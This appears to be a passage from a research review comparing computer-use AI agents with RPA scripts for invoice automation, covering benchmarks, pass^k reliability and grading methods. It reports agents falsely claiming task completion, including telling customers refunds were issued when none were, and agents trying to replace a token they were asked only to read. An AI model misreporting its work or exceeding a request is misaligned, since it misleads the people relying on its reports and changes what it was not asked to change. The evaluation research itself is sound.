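Sometimes the page doesn't arrive at all. Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, tested this by putting a proxy, a program that relays web traffic, between the agents and three existing benchmarks. The proxy altered some of the traffic on its way to the agent, so neither the agent nor the website needed any changes. (Bai and colleagues describe this work as an analysis of repeated runs that can't interfere with the websites, but interfering with the traffic is its whole method.)

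Kara and colleagues added three main faults:

- In a network error, the proxy waited ten seconds and then showed an error page, as a browser does when the connection drops.
- In a server error, it returned code 500, with which a website reports a fault of its own.
- In a page fault, it held back the page's JavaScript (the code that makes buttons and menus work) for ten seconds, so that parts of the page looked broken or did nothing.

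A person would usually reload the page in all three cases. In a second round, Kara and colleagues added a short instruction telling the agent to reload after a network or server error. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to reload | Server error | Server error, told to reload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, 660 tasks | 12.4 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
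| REAL, 112 tasks on copies of well-known sites | 17.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| WebVoyager, 643 tasks on live sites | 42.0 | 2.0 | 41.0 | 30.0 | 41.0 |

Network errors reduced the number of successful tasks by 70% to 95%. On WebArena, the agent mostly gave up, taking about three steps per task instead of nearly 13. The WebVoyager agent did better with server errors because its harness sent it to Google whenever it got stuck, but this didn't help when it had no connection. Slow JavaScript made almost no difference on the live sites but did more harm on the imitation sites, which load fewer scripts.

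All these agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the percentages are out of date. On WebVoyager, the instruction, only a few sentences long, restored nearly all of the lost successes, so the agent could already do the tasks and had only lacked a sensible response to an error page. A harness could reload such pages without involving the model, but it should not do this right after the agent has clicked Save, because reloading may send the form a second time.

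Kara and colleagues also tried a deceptive pop-up that offered free bitcoin. The GPT-4o agent clicked it in 109 of 112 tasks.

### Long tasks on live websites

Live sites are difficult for agents even when nothing is broken. *CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 420 tasks for 108 real websites, and most of the tasks involve several sites. For example, an agent that has to choose a laptop might filter by price in one shop, check stock in two others, look for recurring complaints in the reviews and watch a video. The average task includes seven complicated actions, such as dragging a map, and four things the agent has to interpret visually.

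On 198 of these tasks, the best agent, Manus, fully succeeded 8.0% of the time. Perplexity's Comet reached 6.0% but earned much more partial credit than any other system. Twelve graduate students, given an hour per task, fully succeeded only 10.0% of the time.

The marking was strict. A task counted as a success only if the answer met every requirement, and when the students failed, they had usually overlooked one. The full-success rates are therefore of little use for predicting how agents would do on a short, routine job, and the scores for single actions are more useful. Agents scored zero on reading a value from a chart and 11% on choosing a date range. The wholesaler's agent has to set a date filter before it can do anything else.

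Xu and colleagues left out 31 of their 139 candidate websites because the sites block automated visitors or require a login. They also excluded tasks that involve real payments, private account data or lasting effects, such as sending an email. The invoice job needs a login, uses private data and changes the accounts, any of which would exclude it. These exclusions make the benchmark safe to run but remove much of the work that firms want to automate.

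### Do agents survive redesigns that break scripts?

Vendors present adaptability as the main advantage of agents over scripts, and the claim is plausible. All four selectors failed on the redesigned portal in the previous section, but an agent can read the column headings and will probably choose the invoice.

*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) gave agents the same goals on an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six designs from different eras of the web. Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small open model, completed 20% to 28% of the tasks, depending on the design, when it read the page's code, and 3% to 21% when it used marked screenshots. People completed 97% overall.

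The agent that read code adapted to new designs, in that its success rate seldom changed much from one design to another, whereas a script recorded on the oldest design would probably have completed almost nothing on the newest. But the agent was still unreliable, failing about three quarters of the tasks in every design. Current models should score far higher. The gap between agents that read code and those that read screenshots may also have narrowed, since models have become better at reading images.

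Training can take this adaptability away. Ishmam and Marino trained another small model, Qwen-3 4B, only on the oldest design. It completed 23% of tasks on that design but only 10% on the fifth. When they trained it on five designs, it completed 30% on the unseen sixth. A vendor that tunes an agent closely to one version of a portal may make it more likely to fail when the portal changes, as a script does.

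Scripts can survive some changes well. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) reports a test of fixed programs that ran on phone screens without a model. Larger text, a dark theme or a switch to French broke at most 10% of them on average, while interruptions such as a notification or a permission request broke between 83% and 100%. The web scripts that Zhang and colleagues tested broke far more often than the phone programs did under those display changes, but the sites' code had also changed, and sometimes the steps of the task had too.

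An agent's advantage should therefore be greatest when a site rearranges its steps or puts something in the way, but agents can still fail in these cases. The models in Bai and colleagues' tests lost about a fifth of their checkpoints to pop-ups, and in Wu and colleagues' phone tasks an incoming call could reduce an agent's successes to zero.

A script normally keeps working until the website changes, but an agent may get worse when its vendor updates the model or the harness. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a firm should repeat its tests after every such update, even if the portal looks unchanged.

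If the portal has changed so much that the agent can't tell an invoice from an order confirmation, the agent should stop rather than try to adapt. The harness in *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark for old Windows software, lets the model end the run by reporting that the screen is not as expected. In the invoice job, a clerk could then look at the new portal before the agent entered anything from it.

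## Whether an agent succeeds every time and knows when it has failed

An agent that stops at an unfamiliar screen is easier to deal with than one that enters every invoice on Monday, misses one on Tuesday, and reports on both days that it has finished. When the agent stops, a clerk can see what is left to do. Most published success rates come from a single run of each task, so they don't show how often the agent would succeed again or whether its reports can be trusted.

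### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The usual measure of repeated success is pass^k, the estimated probability that $k$ separate runs of the same task all succeed. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, calculate it by running each task $n$ times and counting the successes, $c$:

$$\text{pass}^k = \text{mean over tasks of } \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

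The top of the fraction counts the ways to choose $k$ runs from the successful ones, and the bottom counts the ways to choose $k$ runs from all of them. Suppose the agent does the invoice job correctly in 7 of 10 trial runs, and the wholesaler wants to know the chance of three good mornings in a row:

$$\binom{7}{3} \Big/ \binom{10}{3} = \frac{35}{120} \approx 0.29.$$

Simply cubing 0.7 gives 0.34. That shortcut comes out too high on average, because the 7 in 10 is itself only an estimate.

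Another common measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. For the same agent and three runs, it is 0.99. This measure is useful to a programmer who can try three suggestions and keep the one that works, but it is of little use for the invoice job, because every attempt changes the accounts.

Pass^k also depends on whether the failures fall on the same tasks. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks 10 times and succeed in 70% of their runs. One always completes the same seven tasks and always fails the other three, so its pass^3 is 0.70. The other succeeds in 7 of its 10 runs on every task, so its pass^3 is 0.29. A firm can use the first agent by giving the three failed tasks to a clerk, but it would have to check every run of the second.

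### How small errors add up

As with scripts, an agent is less likely to succeed as a job gets longer. If each step has a 99% chance of going right, the chance that 20 steps all go right is $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$, and for 50 steps it is about 0.61. Similarly, an agent that gets the whole job right on 90% of mornings has a 12% chance of getting through 20 working days without a fault.

This arithmetic is only a rough guide because it treats the steps as independent and ignores mistakes the agent repairs. The risk is also rarely spread evenly. A job with nineteen steps that never fail and one date picker that fails 18% of the time also has a success rate of 82%. Shortening that job would hardly help unless it removed the date picker, whereas a script that set the date would prevent nearly all the failures. It is therefore worth finding out where an agent fails before trying to improve every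 step.

### Why a task succeeds on one day and fails on the next

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues looked for the causes of uneven results on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs such as browsers and spreadsheets. Agent S3, running on GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. It therefore succeeded in some runs and failed in others on about 42% of the tasks.

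They then changed one thing at a time and ran each task three times. The table gives pass^3, the share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs.

| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomness in the model's choices | Qwen3-VL 8B | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| | OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% |
| | UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | GPT-5 | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 55.7% |
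| | Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| | Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% |

A language model normally draws each word at random from a range of likely ones, so it can make a different choice on the same page. Turning this randomness off helped two models and hurt the third, and none became dependable. With it off, OpenCUA succeeded in 25.9% of single runs but completed only 18.0% of tasks in all three runs. One likely reason is that the computer still varies from run to run. Even without randomness, a model may choose differently when a window takes a moment longer to open, and it may also repeat the same bad choice every time. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also gave each agent a fixed plan to follow in every run, Qwen returned to 21.9%, about where it had started.

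The changes were only cosmetic, but Claude's score still fell by more than chance would easily explain. GPT-5's score also fell, but by too little to rule out chance. Kimi's results were already so uneven that the changes could hardly make them less consistent.

Clearer instructions helped all three models. "Enter today's invoices" could mean the invoices dated today or the ones that arrived today. An agent may read it one way on Monday and the other way on Tuesday, but the firm wants only one of these readings. The measured gain is probably overstated, though, because the researchers wrote the clearer instructions with the help of the program that marks the tasks. A firm can do something similar by deciding how it will check the result and putting that in the instructions.

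Explaining an agent's mistakes helped more than giving it clearer instructions. In another test, an agent that failed could try again up to five times. GPT-5's pass^3 rose to 55.7% when it was told only that it had failed, slightly below its score with clearer instructions and a single attempt. The score rose to 63.2% when a simulated user also explained what was wrong. A firm can't copy this directly, because someone must already know that the run failed and why.

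Rewording an instruction can affect an agent's performance even when the meaning stays the same. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and rephrased each instruction in five ways. Many models coped well with technical faults, such as a tool that failed to respond, but did worse when a request was reworded. Once an agent has passed its trials, the wording of its instructions should therefore stay exactly the same.

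### Repeated runs on newer models

The best models of late 2026 are much more consistent on OSWorld. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 OSWorld tasks. The agent fully solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. Its pass^5 was therefore 84%, slightly below its single-run average of 87.2%. It resembles the first of the two imaginary agents, whose failures a firm can plan around.

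The agent's results varied less than its methods. When asked to tidy a list of film titles in a spreadsheet, it succeeded in all five runs, but took seven, six, five, six and two rounds of actions. In the longest run it entered formulas row by row, while in the shortest it filled the whole column at once.

But these tasks are short, averaging about six rounds of actions. On OSWorld2, whose tasks took Astra about 43 to 53 rounds, it scored between 67% and 77% depending on how much reasoning it did. Those scores include partial credit and come from single runs, so they don't measure how often it would complete the same long task again.

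Results are less encouraging on Terminal-Bench, another set of long tasks, where agents type commands instead of clicking. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined five runs per task. Claude Fable 5.1 had a recorded pass on 43 of the 66 tasks, but on 21 of those 43 at least one of the five runs failed. Across five recent agents, 68 of 180 recorded passes were unstable in this way. The rate may not carry over to web pages, but the results show that even a strong new model can pass a task on one run and fail it on another.

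An average success rate can hide inconsistency between runs. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 small interface tasks in each of two runs. Yet 17.3% of the tasks had a different outcome the second time, with equal numbers of new failures and new successes.

Measurements of an agent's consistency can vary from one series of runs to another. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on 50 professional tasks, and its score changed between pass, partial and fail on 46% of them. In a separate series on 87 tasks, which included those 50, the share was 25%.

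### When an agent reports that it has finished

Many harnesses treat the agent's completion claim as the result of the run. To test how far such claims can be trusted, Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) built six imitation Russian-language websites for *WebPageBench*, including a shop, a rail ticket office and a hotel search. Each site logs events, such as a user adding two units of an item to the basket.

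A task succeeds only if the log contains every required event with the right details. Buying a rail ticket, for example, requires seven: two cities, a date, a train, a tariff, an addition to the basket and a successful payment. An agent that gets only the tariff wrong meets the other six conditions but still fails. Of the 152 tasks, 65 are original scenarios and 87 are copies with a changed interface, such as a typed date in place of a calendar.

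Emelyanov and colleagues ran 24 combinations of model and harness on all the tasks, once each. The table shows some of them.

| Model | Harness | Claimed completion | Log confirmed success | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenManus | 100% | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Ouroboros, fresh memory | 86.8% | 79.6% | 79.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenHands | 63.8% | 62.5% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | OpenManus | 100% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
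| Gemini 3.8 Flash | OpenHands | 46.1% | 57.2% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | OpenManus | 100% | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Screenshots only | 49.3% | 48.0% | 37.5% |
| Fara-1.5 9B | Screenshots only | 57.2% | 63.8% | 49.3% |

The largest gap between claimed and confirmed success was 41 percentage points. With the OpenManus harness, GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to have finished all 152 tasks but had finished only 90 according to the log. Because it claimed success after every run, its claims could not be used to tell successes from failures. The same model in the OpenHands harness made false claims on only about 3% of tasks, so the harness greatly affected how reliable its claims were.

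Some agents completed tasks without claiming to have done so. Gemini 3.8 Flash in OpenHands completed 87 tasks but ended 18 of them without a completion claim. A run that hits a time limit or a harness error also ends without a claim, so a missing claim doesn't show that the agent judged the task a failure. Whatever the cause, someone may rerun a finished job and enter its invoices twice.

An agent can also claim success about as often as it succeeds and still misjudge many individual tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, working from screenshots alone, claimed success on 49.3% of tasks and completed 48.0%, but only 37.5% of tasks were both claimed and completed. About a quarter of its claims were false, and it didn't report more than a fifth of its successes.

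The best harness depended on the model. OpenManus gave Gemini its highest score and GPT-5.6 Luna its lowest. Each combination ran only once, so a difference of a few points could be chance, but Luna's scores ranged over 20 points, or about 31 tasks.

Access to the page's elements, through the DOM, also helped. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 73.7% to 76.3% of tasks when its harness supplied both the DOM and a screenshot, compared with 48.0% from screenshots alone. Yuan and colleagues found that the older Gemini 3 Pro completed 59.2% of their tasks with the DOM alone and 75.9% when it also had screenshots. The two tests used different sites, but both suggest that an agent does best with the DOM and screenshots together.

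False claims of success are common outside WebPageBench too. On disturbed pages, Bai and colleagues' agents claimed several times more successes than they achieved. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 customer-service runs in which eight models used tools to change bookings and orders. In a typical false claim, the agent told a customer that a refund had gone to their card when the database had no record of it. Agents ended 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs with false claims of success.

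Those percentages are shares of failed runs, and most runs succeeded. The share of success claims that were false is more useful to a clerk who reads only the agent's reports. If every successful run also ended with such a claim, that share was about one in nine in the airline tasks and slightly higher in retail.

In the telecom tasks, only 3% of failures ended with a false claim. The simulated customer in these tasks could check the device's state independently and might have objected before the agent closed the case. Advani suggests that this second check explains the low rate, but the telecom tasks also differed in other ways. The idea is worth testing on web pages.

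### Whether an agent knows when it may be wrong

An agent that made mistakes but flagged the doubtful cases would still be useful, since a clerk could check only those. Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents can do this by asking each one, after every task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. They used GAIA, a set of research tasks that involve browsing and files, and 26 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark.

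They measured calibration and discrimination, which are easy to confuse. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that about 80 of every 100 answers given with 80% confidence are right. It discriminates well if it is more confident when it has succeeded than when it has failed. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence after every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a clerk decide which cases to check.

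Newer models, especially the Claude models, were noticeably better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matched their actual success rate. Discrimination, the ability to assign higher confidence to successes than to failures, generally improved on τ-bench. On GAIA it did not improve noticeably, and some of the newest models were worse than older ones. A vendor may therefore be right that an agent's confidence is accurate on average, even if that confidence doesn't help a firm find the mistakes.

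Rabanser and colleagues also conclude that 24 months of progress brought only small gains in overall reliability. This finding depends partly on how they define reliability. Their measure of consistency for one task is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed. It is 0.16 for 7 successes in 10, and 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails. This suits their aim of separating reliability from ability, but a buyer would prefer the agent that always succeeds. The measure may also help explain why smaller models often looked as consistent as larger ones.

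### How to check whether a task succeeded

If the agent's report isn't enough, something else has to check its work. The main automatic methods use different evidence and produce different errors.

| Method | What it examines | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | The database, files or answer at the end of the run | Harmful steps that left no trace; correct results its author didn't foresee |
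| Event log | The actions the site recorded during the run | The order of events; anything the site doesn't log |
| Model as judge | Screenshots or a transcript of the run | Runs that look finished but aren't |

**Checking the final state** would mean retrieving today's invoices from the accounting system and comparing their numbers and totals with the PDFs. This check ignores the steps the agent took, so it would not detect that the agent had deleted an old invoice by mistake and then restored it. Yuan and colleagues chose this method for their benchmark because it lets agents take any route to the result.

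Programs that check an agent's work are usually accurate when people write them carefully. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two automatic grading methods with human judgement on 120 desktop tasks. A program that read the application's exact state matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, while a model acting as judge matched it on 95. The model often had only part of the evidence, and some runs looked right on the screen when the underlying data was wrong.

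Programs that grade agents can contain mistakes. In *SCALECUA* (2026), automatically generated checks agreed with expert reviewers on only 82.5% of 160 runs. People also make mistakes when they write test tasks and answer keys. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Those errors also made agents look overconfident, because correct answers they were sure of were marked wrong.

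**Checking an event log** can catch a wrong step that the final state hides. But WebPageBench doesn't put its conditions in order, so the check can't require an agent to review a form before submitting it unless the site enforces that order. The method also works only if the site records the right events and shares them. The wholesaler could probably use its own accounting system's log, but it has no access to the supplier's.

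**Using a model as judge** is the most flexible method, since a model can read a recording of almost any task, but the judge tends to accept a confident agent's claims. Advani asked five models to tell false claims of success from true ones and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false claim as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No combination of judge and instructions scored above 0.65, even when the judge had the full specification of the task.

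Confident closing words such as "successfully" made the judges more likely to accept a run, whether or not it had worked. A much simpler program that had learned word patterns from marked examples scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. It needs little enough computing to check every run, but a firm would first need marked examples of its own. A score of 0.83 is good enough for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for accepting runs without that review.

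Better design can make a judge considerably more accurate. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures agreement with people using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Its new judge scored 0.64 and 0.58 on two sets of runs, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for WebVoyager's judge and 0.44 and 0.26 for WebJudge. Giving the older judges a newer model helped only modestly, so most of the improvement came from the way the new judge examines a run. The new judge also wrongly passed only about 1% of the failed runs in the first set, and this type of error matters most when nobody reviews the verdict.

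### How marking can inflate a score

Weak checks affect the success rates that vendors advertise. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) examined all 643 tasks of WebVoyager, the live-site benchmark, and found 11 kinds of problem with the tasks and with how different companies had run them.

Some problems came from the tasks themselves. More than 75 tasks contained fixed dates that had since passed, and researchers replaced them in different ways. About 15% asked for facts that a model might remember, such as the world record for the 100 metres. Few tasks required the agent to stay on the intended website, so an agent that got stuck could look up the answer elsewhere, which it couldn't do if it were looking for an invoice in a supplier's portal.

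Other problems came from the scoring. The makers of Browser Use, a web agent, removed 55 tasks as impossible, though Akkil and colleagues judged many of them merely difficult. The makers then had people recheck the runs that an automatic judge had marked as failed or uncertain, but not those marked successful, so the review could only raise the score. Skyvern, another agent company, changed a task from finding a five-star recipe to finding one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier.

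Akkil and colleagues rewrote the benchmark with fixed websites, adjustable dates and written marking rules. Two people marking the same run then agreed 95.9% of the time. In their tests, OpenAI's January 2025 agent, Operator, completed 68.6% of the new tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original ones. Its success rate was 100% on Apple's site and 35% on the hotel site Booking.com.

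The new version also replaced easy tasks with harder ones, so the 18-point difference doesn't show that OpenAI's figure was wrong by that much. Several of the researchers work for Emergence AI, which makes a competing agent. Operator is now an old agent, so its score is weak evidence of how current products perform. But the faults in the marking don't depend on the agent, and a buyer can ask any vendor which tasks it left out and who checked the successes.

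### Reliability measures for financial firms

A bank needs more than a benchmark score before it lets an agent access its accounts. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft for comment, proposes a standard document for each agent a firm uses. Hsu formerly headed the US agency that supervises national banks. The document would state how much the agent does alone, where it works, which actions it may take and what controls restrict it. The firm would then test whether the agent stays within those limits.

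The proposal draws its measures largely from Rabanser and colleagues. It asks for repeated runs and separate results for:

- success across runs;
- consistency when the same request comes in a different form;
- performance when something on the system changes or fails;
- compliance with the firm's rules;
- forbidden actions that the agent attempted, and how many of them the controls blocked;
- recognition of cases outside its remit;
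- accuracy of its stated confidence, where a firm can measure it.

Hsu and colleagues deliberately don't combine these measures into one score. The firm sets a minimum for each measure before testing, and a high average can't make up for failing a critical safety minimum. For the invoice job, a firm might accept an agent that leaves 5% of invoices for a clerk but reject one that ever changes a supplier's bank details. A change of model or harness can invalidate the result, which fits the large harness effects in WebPageBench.

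The draft says that firms should do more runs where results vary or mistakes are more serious, but the number needed can be large. An agent that succeeds only 55% of the time has a 5% chance of five successes in a row. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time on one job, a firm would need about 300 runs without a failure.

Testing the agent on the live system every morning for a month would provide only about 20 runs, and any mistakes would end up in the real accounts. With a test copy of the accounting system, the wholesaler could replay old invoices hundreds of times. The wholesaler should vary the invoices as well as repeat them, because 300 successes with the same ten PDFs would show only that the agent can handle those ten.

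## Scripts and agents compared on the same work

The wholesaler can't use separate tests of scripts and agents to decide which should fetch its invoices, because the tasks, websites and scoring differ. A few researchers have tested competing methods on the same work. Two of their studies compare a script with a browser agent, and a third compares agents that use screens with agents that call APIs.

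### Breast-imaging reports from one portal

In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) automated a job much like the wholesaler's. A Brazilian breast specialist used to sign in to a laboratory's web portal, look up each patient and save her mammography and ultrasound reports as PDFs. The portal had no download button, so the specialist had to use the print option. It also listed pre-operative letters under names very similar to the reports' names.

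The script used Playwright, a library for controlling a browser from code. The agent used a harness called browser-use with Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small Google model from 2025. Each had to collect only the reports from 2024 and 2025. Both worked through the same 69 patients, then repeated the task a week later. There were 71 reports to collect in each round, or 142 in total.

| Both rounds together | Script | Agent |
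|---|---|---|
| Wanted reports downloaded | 142 | 137 |
| Wanted reports missed | 0 | 5 |
| Unwanted documents downloaded | 5 | 11 |
| Unwanted documents left alone | 309 | 303 |
| Accuracy | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Time per patient | 16.07 seconds | 207.21 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |
| Change in accuracy between rounds | 0.44 points | 3.51 points |
| Change in share of wanted reports found | 0 points | 7.04 points |

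Accuracy here is the share of all 456 decisions that were right. It makes both methods look better than they are, because most documents on the portal were unwanted and a program that downloaded nothing would have scored 69%. The number of mistakes is a clearer measure. The script made 5 and the agent made 16.

The agent's mistakes were also unevenly spread between the two rounds. The published changes imply that it made twelve in the first, including all five missed reports, and four in the second. The script made two in one round and three in the other. In its better round the agent was almost as accurate as the script, but nobody could have predicted which round that would be. Schulz and colleagues didn't find out why the results differed.

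The developers found the cause of the script's mistakes. The portal could show a report in a frame, which is a page displayed inside another page. The script chose the largest frame, which wasn't always the one with the report, and sometimes it tried to read a frame that was still loading. The developers first suspected the size of the browser window on the cloud machine, but traced the problem to the frames using the logs. They corrected the rule for choosing a frame, and the fault did not return in later tests. The agent missed five reports, but there was no similar line of code to correct.

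### Weaknesses of the portal study

Schulz and colleagues also report that the agent collected every expected report for all 65 patients registered with the laboratory. That can't be true of the first round, in which it missed five reports. The rate was 92% (60 out of 65) if the five belonged to different patients, and 98% if they all belonged to one. The paper's conclusion that the two methods are equally reliable depends partly on the 100% figure, so the counts in the table are a better guide.

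The agent also had more help than the comparison suggests. Fixed code filtered the exams by date and keyword and captured the PDFs, and a second model could take over when the first was unavailable. The results are therefore for a mixture of agent and script, and they might have been worse if the agent had done everything itself, or better with a stronger model.

Both programs encountered duplicate reports on the portal. They treated any two reports whose texts were at least 90% alike as the same report, which raised both accuracy scores. This rule wouldn't suit the wholesaler, because two bills for the same hinges in different months may be more than 90% alike.

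The portal's layout stayed the same throughout, so the study couldn't test the agent's supposed advantage in adapting to changes, but its published costs give a fair idea of how much that advantage would have to save. At ten invoices a day and 250 working days a year, the script would cost $75 a year and the agent about $468. One or two extra repairs to the script could cost as much as the difference, which is less than $400. At 1,000 invoices a day, the difference grows to about $39,000 a year, and the agent would need 57 hours of browser time every day, which would require running several browsers at once.

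These figures exclude development costs. The agent's cost covers both the model and cloud computing, which Schulz and colleagues don't report separately. A cheaper model might therefore save less than a buyer expects, because the cloud machine would still have to run for three and a half minutes per patient.

### A test in which the form kept changing

*Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025) compared a UiPath robot with Anthropic's computer-use agent (running on Claude Sonnet 4) on three exercises from a practice website for RPA developers. One exercise was to copy data from a spreadsheet into a web form whose fields moved after every entry.

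| Task | Successful runs, script | Successful runs, agent | Time per run, script | Time per run, agent | Development, script | Development, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the changing form | 10 of 10 | 0 of 1 | 140 s | none completed | 40 min | none completed |
| Watch a share price | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 54 s | 110 s | 38 min | 10 min |
| Read four invoices | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 20 s | 203 s | 240 min | 15 min |

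The script outperformed the agent even when the layout changed. The agent found the right fields on the changing form, but its software froze after several actions and it never finished. Schulz and colleagues cite this study as evidence that agents adapt better to changing interfaces, but only one interface in the study changed, and the agent's single run on it failed.

The script's success doesn't show that scripts can survive redesigns, because the fields kept their labels when they moved. Průcha and colleagues point out that business systems rarely shuffle their forms like this. Real updates also rename elements and reorder steps, changes that broke many of Zhang and colleagues' scripts.

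Upgrades of real software make a fairer test. *SKILL.nb* (2026) describes a test that saves an agent's workflows on version 15.7 of GitLab, a platform for software developers, and reuses them on versions 16.11 and 18.9. One change is to the control that opens a project's history, so the agent has to click the link that shows the number of commits (saved changes) instead. A person would probably find that link in seconds, but a script would need a new selector.

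The agent's clearest advantage in Průcha and colleagues' study was development time. For the invoice task, prompting the agent took 15 minutes, while developing the script took four hours. Those four hours included an hour learning about text recognition and another correcting the developer's own error. Only one developer built each script, and did so only once. An experienced developer would narrow the gap, though probably not close it.

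Each invoice run handled four invoices and cost about $0.28. Four of the ten runs failed, often after the agent had opened an office program it didn't need. With so few runs, the difference between six and ten successes could be due to chance. Current models should fail less often.

### Screens, prepared tools and direct API calls

Where a system has an API, an agent doesn't have to use the screen. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving the same models three ways to do 729 tasks in the business systems ServiceNow (IT support), GitLab, and ERPNext (accounting and stock).

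The first agent used a browser. The second chose from prepared tools that each performed one operation, such as creating an incident record. The third typed commands in a terminal and wrote its own calls to the system's API. The table shows the share of tasks completed and the average model cost per task. Its last column covers a further test with two of the models, in which the agent had no terminal and only one general tool that could send any request to the API.

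| Model | Browser | Prepared tools | Terminal | One general API tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.7%, $0.56 | 73.5%, $0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 78.7%, $1.22 | 79.2%, $0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.5%, $0.19 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9%, $0.69 | 37.1%, $0.11 | 77.5%, $0.09 | not tested |

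Three of the four models were about as successful in the browser as in the terminal, but cost two to six times as much to run there. Gemini, the fourth, did worse in the browser and cost nearly eight times as much. Much of the extra cost comes from reading long page descriptions and screenshots at every step.

The prepared tools did badly mainly because they didn't cover everything the tasks required. Of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, 210 needed an operation that no tool provided. Even on tasks that all three agents could in principle do, the tools often left out required fields, and Sonnet completed 51.6% of these tasks with the tools, compared with 72.7% through the terminal. Bechard and colleagues used tool collections that other developers had published, but a firm that wrote tools for its own job could cover every field it needed, perhaps only a dozen for posting an invoice.

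The best interface also depended on the task. In ServiceNow, the terminal agent created records correctly 89% of the time, and the browser agent 67%. But when the task was to act as another user, the browser agent succeeded 95% of the time and the terminal agent never did. The API returned a success code, but the user did not change because the switch depended on browser cookies. The wholesaler should therefore retrieve each invoice after posting it, even when it posts through an API, to check that it was saved.

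Access to an API didn't make the models consistent. Bechard and colleagues tested ten variants of each type of ServiceNow task, changing details such as names and dates. Through the terminal, Opus completed 79% of the tasks but completed all ten variants for only 41% of the task types. In the browser, the share of task types with all ten variants completed was slightly higher for both Claude models (48% for Opus) but much lower for GPT-5.4 (15%, compared with 46% through the terminal).

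Using an API did not prevent unwanted changes either. In two of 200 tasks that each asked for one new record, the terminal agent created two, and the grading program passed one of these runs. When asked to read a news feed's token, a kind of password, agents on three of the four models tried to replace it. The browser agent may have made similar mistakes, but its logs don't distinguish a click that submits a form from one that opens a menu.

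All the researchers work for ServiceNow, whose platform was one of those tested. They describe their tasks as simple. The main limit on the result is that it applies only where there is a good API, which the supplier's portal lacks. The study also compares agents only with other agents, although an ordinary program can make the API call without a model when the same fields go to the same place every day.

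### Dividing up the invoice job

Suppose the wholesaler's accounting system has an API and the supplier's portal does not. The evidence then favours a different method for different steps.

| Step | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in, set the date filter, download the PDFs | Script | The steps repeat daily, and agents often fail at date pickers |
| Read the number, date and total | Script for a single layout, model for many | Each new layout would need its own rules |
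| Tell an invoice from a reminder or a credit note | Model choosing from a fixed list | Suppliers word these documents differently |
| Check for duplicates and wrong sums | Script | The rules are exact |
| Post the invoice | Script calling the API | The fields have names, and a rejected entry returns an error |
| Deal with a redesigned portal | Agent, with a person checking the result | The steps are new, and the work is rare |

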